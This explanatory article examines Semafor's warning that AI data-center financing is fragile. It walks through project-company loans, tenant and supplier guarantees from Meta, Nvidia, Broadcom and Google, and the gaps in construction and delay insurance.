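# Semafor's "financial Jenga towers" warning about AI data-center financing

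## What the Semafor article said and what kind of deal it meant

Companies that build AI data centers now pay for much of the work with borrowed money. These deals also include a lease with the technology company that will use the building, insurance on the construction, and payments due as the work advances. On 24 September 2026, Liz Hoffman, business and finance editor of the news site Semafor, warned about such deals in an article headlined *AI’s financial Jenga towers start to wobble*. Semafor labeled it a "View", its term for a journalist's own opinion.

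This account relies on the article's published summary, which makes the claim in a single sentence. Hoffman describes an "exquisitely arranged patchwork of loans, insurance policies, and milestone-triggered payments" and argues that one element falling out of place can expose financial backers and insurers to losses. The financial backers are a deal's lenders, its bondholders and the owners of its equity (the ownership stake, which absorbs losses before the debt does). A milestone-triggered payment falls due only when a stated event happens, such as the power company connecting the site or the builder handing over a finished hall.

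Neither the headline nor the summary mentions a company, so the link to Oracle, the software and cloud company, is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Semafor illustrated the article with a photograph of Oracle's logo. At 10:13 a.m. New York time that day, Duprey (2026), in *Oracle Declares Force Majeure on $165 Billion Project Jupiter Data Center*, reported that Oracle was invoking force majeure, a clause that excuses or postpones a duty when outside events prevent performance. Hoffman's article followed at 2:46 p.m. The next day Rao (2026), in *Oracle force majeure on US data center showcases AI infrastructure risks*, covered the notice for Semafor, again with an Oracle logo by the same Reuters photographer. But Hoffman's headline uses the plural "towers", and the summary concerns a type of deal, so the argument should apply to more than the New Mexico site.

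Data-center projects rely on borrowing partly because even the very rich companies that want the buildings are spending more than they take in. Semafor's business newsletter of 15 September (Semafor, 2026) used analysts' estimates to show that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were on course to spend $66 billion more on capital projects over the following six quarters than their operations would bring in as cash. Nearly all of those projects were for AI. Debt, share sales and deals that move spending off the companies' balance sheets fill the gap. Semafor also calculated that a 10% cut in spending would turn the shortfall into a $74 billion surplus. That $140 billion difference implies total planned spending of about $1.4 trillion, so a cut of roughly 5% would close the gap. These four companies could therefore stop needing outside money fairly easily by building a little less, an option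 that a tenant with weaker cash flow doesn't have.

*Financing the AI buildout*, a study from the Washington think tank Brookings, says AI data centers across the industry could need investment worth 3.6% of GDP every year through 2032, and that a growing share of the money comes through debt structures that mask the real risk. Following one deal from construction to the first rent payment helps show how.

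### Who does what in a data-center deal

The *developer* builds and owns the data center and rents it out. The *tenant*, such as Oracle, signs the lease, and its rent repays the loans. Tenants often buy the computer chips themselves, with separate money. Many then sell the computing power to an AI laboratory, so the rent may depend on a customer that didn't sign the lease.

Developers rarely borrow in their own name for a project of this size. They set up a *project company*, also called a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that owns one data center and borrows against it. The project company holds the land, hires the builders, signs the lease as landlord and owes the debt. The tenant's balance sheet shows a lease, or for a time only a promise to lease later, instead of billions in construction loans. This can mislead a casual reader of the accounts even if nobody conceals anything.

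Lenders supply most of the project company's money. They are usually banks at first and, once the building is running, bond investors who want steady income for many years. The rest is equity from the developer or from investment funds. The fund manager Blue Owl Capital was a longtime equity partner in Oracle's data centers. Bloomberg's *Oracle-Blue Owl Decoupling Rattles Markets Ahead of Debt Deluge* (2025) reported that Oracle confirmed Blue Owl was not contributing equity to a site in Michigan, and that Oracle's shares fell, though the financing was otherwise largely on course.

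*Insurers* sell the project company protection against specified mishaps. One policy may pay to repair storm or fire damage during construction. Another, delay-in-start-up insurance, replaces lost income or interest costs when insured damage makes the project open late. Developers cannot take this cover for granted. On the same day as Hoffman's article, in a separate Semafor piece, McDonnell (2026), in *Data centers have an insurance problem*, described skeptical insurers as the newest headache for developers who already faced hardware shortages, angry neighbors and slow permits. (Life insurers also buy a good deal of data-center debt as investments. In that role they are financial backers. Hoffman lists insurers separately from the backers, which suggests the sellers of policies.)

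Suppose, for illustration, that a data center costs $10 billion. Its owners put in $2 billion, and lenders agree to provide $8 billion at 6% a year. A tenant has already signed a 15-year lease, because without one the lenders would have no reason to expect repayment.

During construction, the project company has no income. It draws the loan in installments as the builders' bills arrive, and interest builds up on whatever it has drawn so far. By the time it has drawn the full $8 billion, interest is $40 million a month. The budget has to include enough to cover the interest until the planned opening date.

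Once the tenant accepts the building, its rent starts to repay the lenders and owners. Suppose the rent is $1.1 billion a year and the tenant also pays the running costs. Repaying $8 billion over 15 years at 6%, in equal yearly amounts, takes about $824 million a year. Lenders collect that first, and the owners get the remaining $276 million or so, nearly 14% a year on their $2 billion. Because the lenders come first, the rent could fall by a quarter before it no longer covered the loan payments.

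That cushion exists only once the tenant is paying rent. If the lease says rent starts when the electricity does, and the building has no electricity for six months, the project company misses $550 million in rent while $240 million of interest comes due. Who has to cover the interest depends on the wording of the lease, the insurance and any promises from stronger companies, which is why Hoffman's "patchwork" is a good description. Each party has priced its own contract on the assumption that the other contracts will work.

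### Four terms lenders use

Most loans to project companies are *non-recourse*, meaning the lender can recover its money only from the project company and its assets, not from the developer's other property. In the example, if the project failed completely, the owners would lose their $2 billion but nothing more. The lenders would take over the building, the lease (if the tenant was still bound by it) and any insurance claims, and would have to recover their $8 billion from those. A developer with ten sites can therefore lose one and keep the other nine, while the lenders to each site depend more on the quality of its lease than on the developer's size or reputation.

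Credit-rating agencies grade debt by how likely they think repayment is. *Investment grade* covers the upper part of the scale, down to BBB- at S&P and Fitch and Baa3 at Moody's. Many insurers and pension funds have rules limiting how much debt they may hold below that line, so crossing it matters more than the small change in risk would suggest. A project company has no history and a single source of income, so its rating depends heavily on the tenant's. If an agency downgrades the tenant, it may also downgrade the project company's debt, even if nothing has gone wrong with the building.

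The *spread* is the extra interest a borrower pays over a safe government bond. Lenders measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If the government pays 4.5% and the project company pays 6%, the spread is 150 basis points. The spread separates fear about a borrower from general changes in interest rates. That fear can cost money even if nobody defaults. If the developer in the example had arranged its loan in a worse month, at a spread of 250 basis points, the yearly repayment would have been about $878 million. The owners would have kept a fifth less from the same building and tenant, and at a high enough spread the project would not have been worth building.

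A *credit default swap* is a contract that pays out if a named borrower defaults. The buyer pays a yearly fee and the seller covers the loss. At a price of 150 basis points, protection on $10 million of debt costs $150,000 a year. If the borrower defaults and its bonds are then worth 40 cents on the dollar, the seller pays $6 million. Dividing the fee by the possible loss gives a rough implied chance of default:

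150,000 ÷ 6,000,000 = 2.5% a year

Traders probably think the true chance is lower, since sellers also want a reward for bearing the risk. Prices move daily, which makes these swaps a favorite gauge of worry about AI borrowing. But traders buy and sell swaps on large companies such as Oracle, and hardly ever on a project company, so a jump in the price reflects doubts about the tenant as a whole and doesn't show which building, if any, is in trouble.

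### Two claims in one comparison

In Jenga, players take turns pulling wooden blocks out of a tower and stacking them on top until the tower falls. In Hoffman's comparison, each contract in a deal is a block that helps hold up the others, so pulling one out may bring down the rest.

That picture can be read as two different claims. The first is that one failed part can make its own deal fail. For example, the power arrives late, so the rent does not start, the insurance does not cover the reason for the delay, and the building's lenders lose money. The second, which financiers call *contagion*, is that one failed deal can damage others, through actual losses or through fear that makes borrowing more expensive for everybody. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other, because a data center might ruin its backers without harming other deals, and a deal that never misses a payment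 might still frighten lenders away from the next one.

Hoffman's summary states the first claim. The patchwork is singular, the element that slips is one of its parts, and the losses fall on the backers and insurers with a stake in it. The plural "towers" in the headline does not add the second, since any number of towers can wobble without touching. What the headline does add is a claim about timing, that the wobbling has begun. The summary is more careful. The word there is "can", which asserts a possibility and no particular likelihood, and what follows is "losses", which might mean anything from a late interest payment to a total write-off. (The game itself is kinder than its reputation: most blocks come out with the tower still standing.)

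The non-recourse loan supports the first claim because lenders can recover their money only from one building, which leaves them more exposed if part of that deal fails. It counts against the second because the lenders' losses can't reach the developer's other sites. Failure would have to spread another way. The same tenant may rent from several developers, the same bank or insurer may have money in many buildings, or investors may treat one failure as evidence about the others. Whether any of this has happened and whether the first claim is true are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

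Two of Hoffman's later articles touch on the wider worry. In *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips*, Hoffman (2026) wrote on 15 October that the lenders who fund the boom were becoming noticeably more fearful and exasperated. This describes lenders as a group, so it is much closer to the second claim, although lenders can all turn gloomy for reasons unrelated to any one deal.

Six days earlier, Hoffman (2026), in *Quinn Emanuel issues warning over data-center financing*, had reported that a March memo from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, setting out worst cases for the AI buildout, was circulating. According to Stan (2026), in *Quinn Emanuel maps how AI data centre debt could unravel*, the memo lists deals involving Google, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave (a company that rents out AI computing power) that could lead to legal disputes if AI chips lose value fast. That scenario fits neither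 claim neatly. Cheap new chips would hurt many data centers in the same month, without one failed deal causing the next. From outside, this could look just like contagion, because spreads would rise together and several borrowers would miss payments at once. Telling the two apart requires knowing what went wrong first, and where.

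## Loans repaid from a tenant's rent, and the companies that guarantee them

Until the rent starts, lenders protect themselves mainly by controlling the order in which money goes in.

In the $10 billion example, the lenders would normally want the owners to spend their $2 billion first. If the project fails early, for instance over a permit, the owners lose their money and the lenders haven't advanced any. Once the owners' money is spent, the project company sends the lenders its bills, usually every month, and they release the next installment after their engineer checks the building work. Loans for equipment can work similarly. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors in a roughly $35 billion purchase of AI chips for the AI lab Anthropic expected to pay out the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrived. Paying in stages keeps the debt roughly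 in line with what the investors could seize after a default.

The lenders usually add the interest from this period to the loan. If the project company draws the $8 billion evenly over 20 months, its average balance is $4 billion, and at 0.5% a month the interest comes to:

$4 billion × 0.5% × 20 = $400 million

That comes out of the same $8 billion, leaving only $7.6 billion for concrete, transformers and wages. By the planned opening date the project company has drawn the full $8 billion, and each extra month costs another $40 million that nobody has agreed to lend. A careful budget includes a reserve for delays, but one large enough for a long delay ties up money the owners would rather use elsewhere.

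Banks generally don't want to wait 15 years for the rent to repay them, so their construction loans tend to run for about five years. The project company is then supposed to pay them off in one go by selling long-term bonds. Even if the building opens on time, bond investors may demand a higher interest rate than the company planned for. Suppose they want 8% instead of 6% and insist on the same cushion of rent above the debt payments. The $824 million a year that would have repaid $8 billion over 15 years would now repay only about $7.05 billion. The owners would have to find the other $950 million or persuade the banks to wait.

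### Why the tenant matters more than the building

If the data center in the example lost its tenant and sold for half its cost, the lenders would recover $5 billion of their $8 billion. If a reliable tenant stays for the full 15 years, the lenders recover everything, whatever the building is worth. So they study the tenant's accounts more closely than the building.

They also have reason to doubt the sale price. Racket News' *Time to Pump the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence Finance?* compares the data centers to a failed shopping mall, whose site somebody might want for another building. But many of the new data centers are in remote places and have little use without AI. If a tenant leaves because demand for AI has dropped, the other possible tenants will probably be cutting back in the same year.

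Two deals from 2025 show what a tenant's credit is worth. Wirz's *Three AI Megadeals Are Breaking New Ground on Wall Street* gave the main terms that November. *Credit's role in the AI Buildout*, by High Yield Harry, a pseudonymous newsletter writer who admits to working with incomplete information, later added detail.

| | Hyperion, Louisiana | Texas and Wisconsin sites |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Meta | Oracle, with OpenAI as the user |
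| Debt | About $27 billion in bonds | $38 billion in bank loans |
| Interest rate | 6.58% | About 6.4% |
| Extra over the tenant's own bonds | About 1.1 percentage points | Almost 2 percentage points |
| Debt falls due | 2049 | After about five years |
| Lease | 20 years, with an exit every four | 15 years |

The two interest rates are similar, but Meta's bondholders are lending for 24 years and Oracle's banks for about five. The third-to-last row is the fairer comparison, and it shows that the lenders to Oracle's sites get nearly twice as much extra interest. Some of the difference is probably due to the size of the loan, which the banks have had to work hard to sell.

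### Hyperion, and Meta's promise to make up the difference

For Hyperion, Meta and Blue Owl set up a project company named Beignet Investor. Blue Owl put in about $3 billion for 80% of it (High Yield Harry's figure is $2.45 billion), and Meta kept 20% for the $1.3 billion it had already spent. The bond investor Pimco bought $18 billion of the debt. Beignet raised all the money at the start, so its lenders can't stop lending halfway. It put what it didn't yet need into US government bonds that mature as construction bills fall due. The drawback is that Beignet owes about $1.8 billion a year in interest on $27 billion at 6.58%, and Meta's rent doesn't begin until June 2029. More than $6 billion of interest builds up before then, partly offset by what the government bonds earn.

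Meta can end the lease every four years, which keeps the full 20-year lease from counting as a long-term liability on its balance sheet. That right alone would have deterred the bondholders, so Meta added a *residual value guarantee*, a promise that the campus will be worth at least a stated amount if Meta leaves. Suppose Meta leaves when Beignet still owes bondholders $25 billion, the guaranteed value is $28 billion, and the campus sells for $12 billion. Meta pays the $16 billion difference, the bondholders get their $25 billion, and Blue Owl gets the remaining $3 billion. If the campus sells for $30 billion, Meta owes nothing.

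According to High Yield Harry, the guarantee applies if Meta leaves in the first 16 years, which includes all four dates on which it could leave before the bonds fall due. Meta also has to pay full rent if construction runs late, and it covers costs above 105% of the budget unless force majeure caused them. These terms make the bonds close to a loan to Meta, and S&P rated them A+, one step below Meta itself. The extra 1.1 points of interest cost about $290 million a year, which Meta in effect pays through its rent to keep the debt off its books and retain the right to leave.

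High Yield Harry nevertheless worries that lenders would lose money if the site quickly became obsolete. That is hard to reconcile with a guarantee meant to exceed the outstanding debt. Bondholders would lose money after an exit only if the guaranteed amount proved too low or Meta failed to pay. Meta may instead have given investors too much. The bonds soon traded at about 110% of their face value, giving Pimco a paper gain of $1.8 billion on its share. The deal also sounds very good for Blue Owl, whose Alexey Teplukhin told Wirz that the firm was aiming for "a fixed-income risk with an equity-like return".

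### Oracle's sites

The $38 billion package, which its main banks named Jacquard, consists of $23.25 billion for a site in Shackelford County, Texas, and $14.75 billion for one in Wisconsin. Vantage Data Centers is developing both sites. Oracle signed the leases, and OpenAI will use the computing power under a $300 billion contract with Oracle.

The tenant here, Oracle, can't leave every four years, but its credit is weaker. S&P rated Oracle BBB in September 2025, two steps above junk, and warned that the next change might be a downgrade. High Yield Harry points out that Oracle's data-center leases generally last 15 to 19 years, while its OpenAI contract lasts five. If OpenAI doesn't renew, Oracle still owes the rent. The owners of the project companies, and then their banks, lose money only if Oracle can't or won't pay.

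The banks depend on refinancing too. Wirz said the loans last five years, while High Yield Harry said four, with two one-year extensions. Either way, the loans fall due with most of the lease still to run, and lenders have to be willing to provide $38 billion of replacement debt at about the same time. Each extra percentage point of interest would cost $380 million a year.

Even the original loans strained the banks. More than 30 took part, where a dozen is usually the limit, and they began pressing other investors to take some of the debt. (A bank can also keep a loan and pay outsiders to bear part of any losses on it, in a deal known as a significant risk transfer.) JPMorgan obtained a rating only from Kroll, a relatively small agency. This shut out the managers of collateralized loan obligations, funds that hold about $1.3 trillion of corporate loans but need a rating from Fitch, Moody's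 or S&P. As a result, the banks were likely to hold more of the debt, and for longer, than they would have liked, though this doesn't mean the loans are bad.

Another difference from Hyperion is who pays for delays. At Abilene, a separate Texas site that Oracle also rents for OpenAI, Oracle owes nothing until the developer has delivered the buildings and utilities. If they are late, the project company has to pay the interest without rent from Oracle, whereas at Hyperion Meta would already be paying rent.

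In Michigan the trouble came earlier, when Blue Owl, Oracle's main backer, did not contribute equity to a $10 billion site. Semafor's *Oracle stock falls over US data center funding troubles* (2025) cited a Financial Times report that Blue Owl declined because of Oracle's rising debt and AI spending. Oracle said it had chosen another equity partner that offered more competitive terms. Both accounts could be true, since an investor worried about a tenant's debt would ask for stricter terms and could lose the deal to a less worried rival.

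The Michigan episode is weak evidence that the deal itself was fragile, because Oracle could replace the missing part of the deal before construction lenders had billions at stake. A replacement would have been much harder to find halfway through construction. But the episode does suggest how much investors had come to focus on Oracle's own finances. Bloomberg concluded that the slightest hint of trouble around data centers was now enough to spook investors.

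### Borrowing a stronger company's credit

OpenAI and Anthropic want buildings and chips on the same scale as Meta but lack its long record of profits, so their suppliers have promised to pay if the AI labs don't. Hoffman (2026), in *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen*, likened this to parents co-signing the lease on a first apartment. The headline refers to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

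A guarantor of this kind pays when the tenant doesn't, usually whatever the reason, up to a limit and subject to conditions. An insurer, by contrast, can refuse to pay if something outside the policy caused the loss. Insurers also collect premiums from many customers, who mostly don't suffer losses at the same time. A guarantor makes a few very large commitments, often to its own customers, and most of its reward comes from selling them things.

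#### Nvidia and OpenAI

Nvidia's guarantee supports a campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build the campus and rent it to OpenAI. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, traced how the guarantee shrank. In July, press reports put it at as much as $250 billion, and Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day. By 14 August it was below $120 billion. The contract Nvidia signed on 17 August caps the guarantee at $105 billion, so the $250 billion figure in Hoffman's July article is out of date.

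Universal Asset Owners (2026) quoted Nvidia's regulatory filing, which applies the limit to all the agreements together and describes them as residual value guarantees on leases for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity. OpenAI plans up to 8 gigawatts for the site. Rooprai and Bautzer explained in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* that if OpenAI defaults, Nvidia covers the gap between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever SB Energy can get by selling the site or finding another tenant. The guarantee also supports part of the rent and power payments. This resembles Meta's promise at Hyperion, except that Nvidia can't control whether the tenant leaves, as Meta can.

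Nvidia signed the guarantee before the loans existed, and the rest of the financing will depend on it. People close to the project told Rooprai and Bautzer that the owners still had to settle the amount of equity, after which they would probably raise project loans and perhaps bonds.

In return, Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI chips to the part of the site it supports. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that each generation of equipment there could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. One generation's sales would thus exceed the most Nvidia could have to pay, although sales are not profit. But if OpenAI defaults, Nvidia, unlike a typical insurer, loses a huge customer in the same month that its guarantee falls due.

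Nvidia responds that its chips are so widely used that another tenant could take over the capacity. That seems right if only OpenAI gets into trouble, but much less so if the whole industry has built too much.

Huang also rejects the charge of "circular financing", in which suppliers fund their customers' purchases. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) quotes his reply that OpenAI will pay the lease. That is correct in a normal year, but the critics are asking about a year when OpenAI can't pay, and the guarantee exists because lenders shared that concern.

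#### Broadcom and Anthropic

Broadcom's guarantee covers chips instead of buildings. The investment firm Apollo (2026) announced the $35 billion deal with Broadcom and Blackstone, another investor, in June 2026. A new company borrows the money, buys racks of tensor processing units (TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom's help) and leases them to Anthropic for five years.

Broadcom backs only part of this deal's debt, so the deal gives a rare view of what a guarantee is worth. Epoch AI lists three layers of debt. Broadcom backs a $6 billion layer that pays 1 percentage point more than US government bonds and a $24 billion layer that pays 5.75%. The last $4.5 billion has no guarantee, is repaid only after the others, and pays 8.5%. The 2.75-point gap between the 5.75% and 8.5% rates reflects both the guarantee and the repayment order, and Epoch AI treats it as the most the guarantee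 could be worth. On $24 billion, that is up to $660 million a year.

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease, or have the racks sold and pay the shortfall. Broadcom could owe at most $29 billion, a figure Cape Fear Advisors found in the company's June quarterly report and cited in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. Nobody has published an estimate of what used TPUs would sell for, so the likely loss after a default could be far below that maximum or fairly close to it. Broadcom's note doesn't name the "customer" whose rent it guarantees, and Cape Fear Advisors had to work out from several companies' filings that it was Anthropic.

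#### Google and Anthropic's landlords

Google owns a stake in Anthropic, which is also a customer for its TPUs. Google's compensation for its guarantees varies by site. At Lake Mariner in New York, the developer TeraWulf rents space to Fluidstack, a computing firm that serves Anthropic. The law firm Paul, Weiss, which advised TeraWulf, says Google backed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations and received warrants (rights to buy shares) for about 14% of TeraWulf. For a group of Texas leases, Quartz (2026) reported that Google was expected to get about 20% of the data-center and power project.

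TeraWulf is building three data centers in Hawesville, Kentucky, for Anthropic, which has signed 20-year leases worth about $19 billion. Faisal (2026), in *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale*, reports that Anthropic and TeraWulf both pay Google a fee for supporting the project, and that this support ends once Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months. TeraWulf expects this to happen in 2028, but Blackstone has warned investors that the rating may take longer.

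*Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026) identifies a further condition in the contract form that TeraWulf filed. For the first six years of coverage, Google can't abandon a lease as long as the Google chips in the building can draw at least half the power reserved for Anthropic's equipment. The lenders' protection therefore depends partly on which brand of chip Anthropic installs.

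### Cheaper money, and the risks that remain

The best argument for these structures is that they have raised a lot of money at manageable interest rates. Epoch AI counted nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's expansion, which Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. The AI lab gets its computers without saving up for them, and the guarantor pays nothing unless something goes wrong. Epoch AI emphasizes the $4.5 billion that investors lent without Broadcom's support, because it shows that some of them would take the risk on Anthropic directly. That is a fair point, but those investors charged 8.5% and provided only about an eighth of the debt.

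Supporters also say that the debt lasts as long as the income that repays it. This is true at Hyperion, where the last lease term and the bonds both end in 2049. In Texas and Wisconsin, however, the loans end about ten years before the leases, and OpenAI's contract with Oracle is also shorter than the leases.

Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, argues that heavily used AI chips may last no more than two years, while the loans that finance them run much longer. This is a serious objection where the chips are the collateral, as in the Broadcom deal. If Dayen is right, the racks would be nearly worthless with three years of payments left, and the lenders would have to rely on Anthropic and Broadcom for payment. The objection applies less to loans for land, power and an empty building, because the building can take new chips when the old ones wear out. Those lenders have more to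 fear from a fall in demand for such sites, which is the Racket News objection.

Either kind of loss is more dangerous when the owners have put in little equity. In the hypothetical $10 billion deal, they put in 20%. Cape Fear Advisors cites reports of about $800 million of equity beneath the roughly $35 billion borrowed for Anthropic's chips, or a little over 2%. That equity would absorb very little if the racks lost value, so Broadcom's promise provides most of the lenders' protection.

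Lenders also seem to have been accepting lower returns for the same risk. High Yield Harry quotes an investment firm as saying that junior data-center debt used to pay 12% to 13% and had dropped to about 9% within two years. Shortly after Pimco bought most of the Hyperion bonds, its investment chief, Dan Ivascyn, told Wirz that a long stretch without economic weakness tends to breed complexity and complacency. In July 2026, Hong reports, staff at the US securities regulator concluded that certain data-center debt falls outside rules that make the sponsors of packaged loans keep some of the risk. Sponsors of that debt can now pass on all the risk, which gives them less reason to be careful.

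The claim that a project company contains losses holds for the developer's other sites, which the non-recourse loan is meant to protect. But a guarantee transfers losses from the project company to a richer company, which is why Hoffman brought up AIG, the insurer that backed risky mortgages before 2008. The guarantee clearly benefits the lenders to a single building, because they now have a claim on Google or Nvidia instead of on a young AI lab.

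However, these guarantees start only once the building is working. Nvidia's guarantee takes effect in phases as data centers enter service between 2028 and 2030. Moadel (2026) explains in *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* that Google's Kentucky support begins only when the last data hall under each lease is ready. This leaves the construction risk with TeraWulf and its lenders. If Anthropic gets its rating on schedule, Google's support could end within months of starting.

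Investors in the Lake Mariner bonds seem to have noticed the gap. Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025) reported more than $10 billion of orders for the $3.2 billion issue, but Moody's and Fitch rated it junk, and it pays 7.75%. Epoch AI thinks the rate is high partly because construction may be delayed and Google's promise is limited. Meta agreed to pay full rent even if its building is late, but few tenants are rich enough for lenders to value such a promise. Most project companies have to rely on their own reserves, their builder's promises and any insurance they can get during construction.

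## Insurance policies, and what they leave uncovered

Insurance companies take part in data-center deals in at least three ways. Some sell policies that pay for accidents at the site, and they lose money when claims exceed premiums. Others sell banks protection against default, and they lose money when a borrower stops paying, almost whatever the reason. Life insurers lend to the projects, using the premiums customers pay for pensions and life cover, and take the same risks as any other lender.

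### Policies on the building and the builder

During construction, the main policy is builder's risk insurance. If an accident damages the works, the insurer pays for repairs up to a limit, minus a deductible that the owner pays. *Data Centres at the Core* (2026), a paper by the law firm Clyde & Co on insuring these projects, says fire is still one of the main causes of loss. It also lists storms, leaks, defective concrete slabs and failed transformers. Weather may be overtaking fire, at least in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported in June that severe weather had become the leading cause of loss among the American data centers Zurich insures.

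Insurance often leaves out the most valuable things in a data center. Clyde & Co says AI chips tend not to be covered, which makes the construction risk look much like that of an office or a warehouse. Developers also import equipment early and store it in warehouses they often don't own, where it can fall outside both the cargo policy and the property policy, according to Insurance Business' *AI data centres put insurers’ capacity and credit risk under stress test*.

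When the building opens, ordinary property insurance replaces the construction policy. It usually comes with business-interruption insurance, which makes up lost income while damage is under repair. According to a Law360 article (2026), this cover typically stops once the building works again, although customers who moved their computing elsewhere may not come back. Cover for off-site problems, such as a failure at the power company, frequently has a lower limit or strict conditions, according to the same article.

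A surety bond protects the owner against the builder's failure. If the builder goes bankrupt or abandons the job, the surety, usually an insurance company, pays for someone else to finish it, up to the amount of the bond. The surety then tries to recover the money from the builder, which an ordinary insurer wouldn't do to its own customer. There is normally no waiting period, but the owner must declare the builder in default and have kept its own side of the contract. A builder idle because the site has no permit generally hasn't defaulted, so the surety owes nothing.

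### When an insurer pays for a late opening

Repairing a damaged hall may cost far less than the rent lost in the meantime. Delay-in-start-up insurance is meant to cover that lost rent. *DSU* (2021), a briefing paper by Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, says lenders increasingly require it before making limited-recourse loans. The typical wording in Swiss Re's *Delay in start-up insurance* (2003) covers fixed costs, profit, and the interest and scheduled loan repayments that the delayed income would have paid. The project company buys the policy, but its loan agreement can entitle the lender to collect the payout.

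The insurer pays only if an accident physically damages insured property during the policy period and the damage makes the project open late. The owner bears the first part of the delay, known as the waiting period. Payments stop at the end of an agreed indemnity period, which Swiss Re recommends making at least as long as a rebuild would take, plus a margin.

Marsh's paper also subtracts any delay that would have happened anyway for an uninsured reason. Suppose one fire holds up the opening by five months and a second fire adds another month. The power company would have been two months late in any case, and the waiting period is one month:

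5 + 1 − 2 − 1 = 3 months

The insurer pays for half of the six-month delay. If the power company had been six months late, the insurer would have paid nothing, even though both fires were insured, because the building couldn't have earned rent without electricity. Swiss Re makes the same point about a rental property with no tenants, where the insurer pays nothing because no rent was lost. So a late grid connection is uninsured, and it can also prevent a payout for a delay caused by something that is insured.

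Data centers often open one hall at a time, which makes it harder to set a single start date for insurance. AXA's *Delay in start-up section*, from a British policy, treats the business as started once the owner takes over any part of the works that can earn revenue. Under that wording, handing over the first hall of a campus might end the cover for the rest. Swiss Re solves this by giving each unit its own opening date and share of the insured sum.

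The policy's limit can run out too. Compute Law Blog, citing Hotaling Insurance, puts typical limits for delay at big AI projects at $500 million to $1.5 billion. For the hypothetical $10 billion data center, which should earn $1.1 billion a year in rent, the lower limit would cover about five and a half months of rent. That may not be enough if the damaged part is hard to replace. Clyde & Co says new gas turbines take eight years to arrive, and warns insurers that a delay claim could use up the whole limit.

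Some developers build their own power plants to reduce the wait for the grid, a delay that insurers don't normally cover. But the added machinery could cause a very long delay that is insured. Insurance Day's *Data centre insurance challenges are beginning to mount up* reports that delay cover is becoming harder to obtain as projects add on-site power.

### Refused permits and late power

The table applies the Marsh and Swiss Re papers to some common reasons for a late opening.

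| Why the data center opens late | Does the delay insurer normally pay? |
|---|---|
| A storm damages a half-built hall | Yes, after the waiting period |
| Rough seas wreck a transformer on its way to the site | Only under marine delay cover |
| A fire damages the power company's substation | Only with an extension, up to a lower limit |
| The power company finishes the grid connection late | No |
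| A regulator refuses a permit | No |
| A supplier delivers equipment late | No |
| The owners run out of money | No |

Delays in getting permits or grid connections don't meet the requirement for physical damage. Marsh also lists "public authority restriction" among the typical exclusions, along with late deliveries, suspension of the work and inadequate funding. In RT Specialty's *Contractors face tough time covering construction delays*, an insurance specialist says that delay cover typically pays only after damage that the builder's risk policy covers. The Swiss Re paper is more than 20 years old, but on this point it is consistent with the newer ones.

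Owners can buy extensions, including one for intervention by civil or military authorities, which sounds closer to a refused permit. But the same Marsh paper lists restrictions by public authorities as an exclusion, so a developer would be unwise to rely on this extension without very specific wording. Swiss Re mentions separate "contingency" policies for force majeure and cost overruns. Techstrong.it says policies for disruption without physical damage exist but are still fairly new and expensive. A particular project might therefore have such cover, but outsiders would rarely know.

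The builder is unlikely to pay for such a delay either. Swiss Re says construction contracts usually make the builder liable for delays that are its own fault and excuse those caused by events beyond its control. The project company therefore bears the cost of a permit problem that nobody at the site caused. The problem can also outlast the insurance, because policies run to a planned completion date and Marsh says insurers generally have no obligation to extend them.

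Clyde & Co advises insurers to include clauses on what happens if work stops, in case a market correction makes some data-center projects unviable. Owners who run out of money may therefore also have less insurance cover. This makes Hoffman's warning more convincing for financial backers than for the firms that insure the buildings. A missed payment or a late power line can easily cost a lender money, but the typical policy seems designed to exclude such losses.

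### Campuses too big to insure in full

Insurers prefer to spread their risk across many sites that are unlikely to be damaged at the same time. Tom Harper of the insurance broker Gallagher told CNBC in April 2026 that this is difficult when $10 billion to $20 billion or more is concentrated on one site. He said it was nearly impossible to insure a $20 billion campus on reasonable terms in 2023, but that such requests came up every week by 2026.

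Clyde & Co describes developers seeking insurance limits of $10 billion for projects worth about $30 billion without their chips. The construction insurance market usually offers no more than $4 billion to $4.5 billion. With the chips, the value at risk on one site could reach $60 billion. The largest bridges and tunnels need only $5 billion to $10 billion of cover, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks*. S&P expects the shortage of cover to persist. Some large insurers now offer a few billion dollars on a single site, but none can cover a whole campus. AM Best, which rates insurers, warns that data centers will need more cover than the property insurance market has ever experienced, as Frank (2026) reports in *Data centers’ insurance needs ‘may be difficult to meet,’ report says*.

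Brokers have responded by recruiting groups of insurers in advance. Marsh launched one such facility, Nimbus, in June 2025 with €1 billion for projects in the UK and Europe. In September, Insurance Journal's *Marsh Extends Nimbus Data Center Facility to US Projects* (2025) gave its limits as $1 billion for construction damage and up to $365 million more for delay. By January, Marsh (2026) was offering up to $2.7 billion, including cover for delay and business interruption. That was about double the combined September limit of $1.365 billion. The rival broker Aon said in July that its own program had reached $5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Aon CEO Greg Case Says Data Center Clusters Could Limit Debt Access* (2026).

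Aon also says that most current data-center projects have insured values below $2 billion, which either program could handle. The shortage is in coverage for the giant campuses, even though insurers are interested in them. S&P thinks data centers could bring insurers $10 billion in new premiums in 2026, about twice what the whole aviation insurance market collects in a year.

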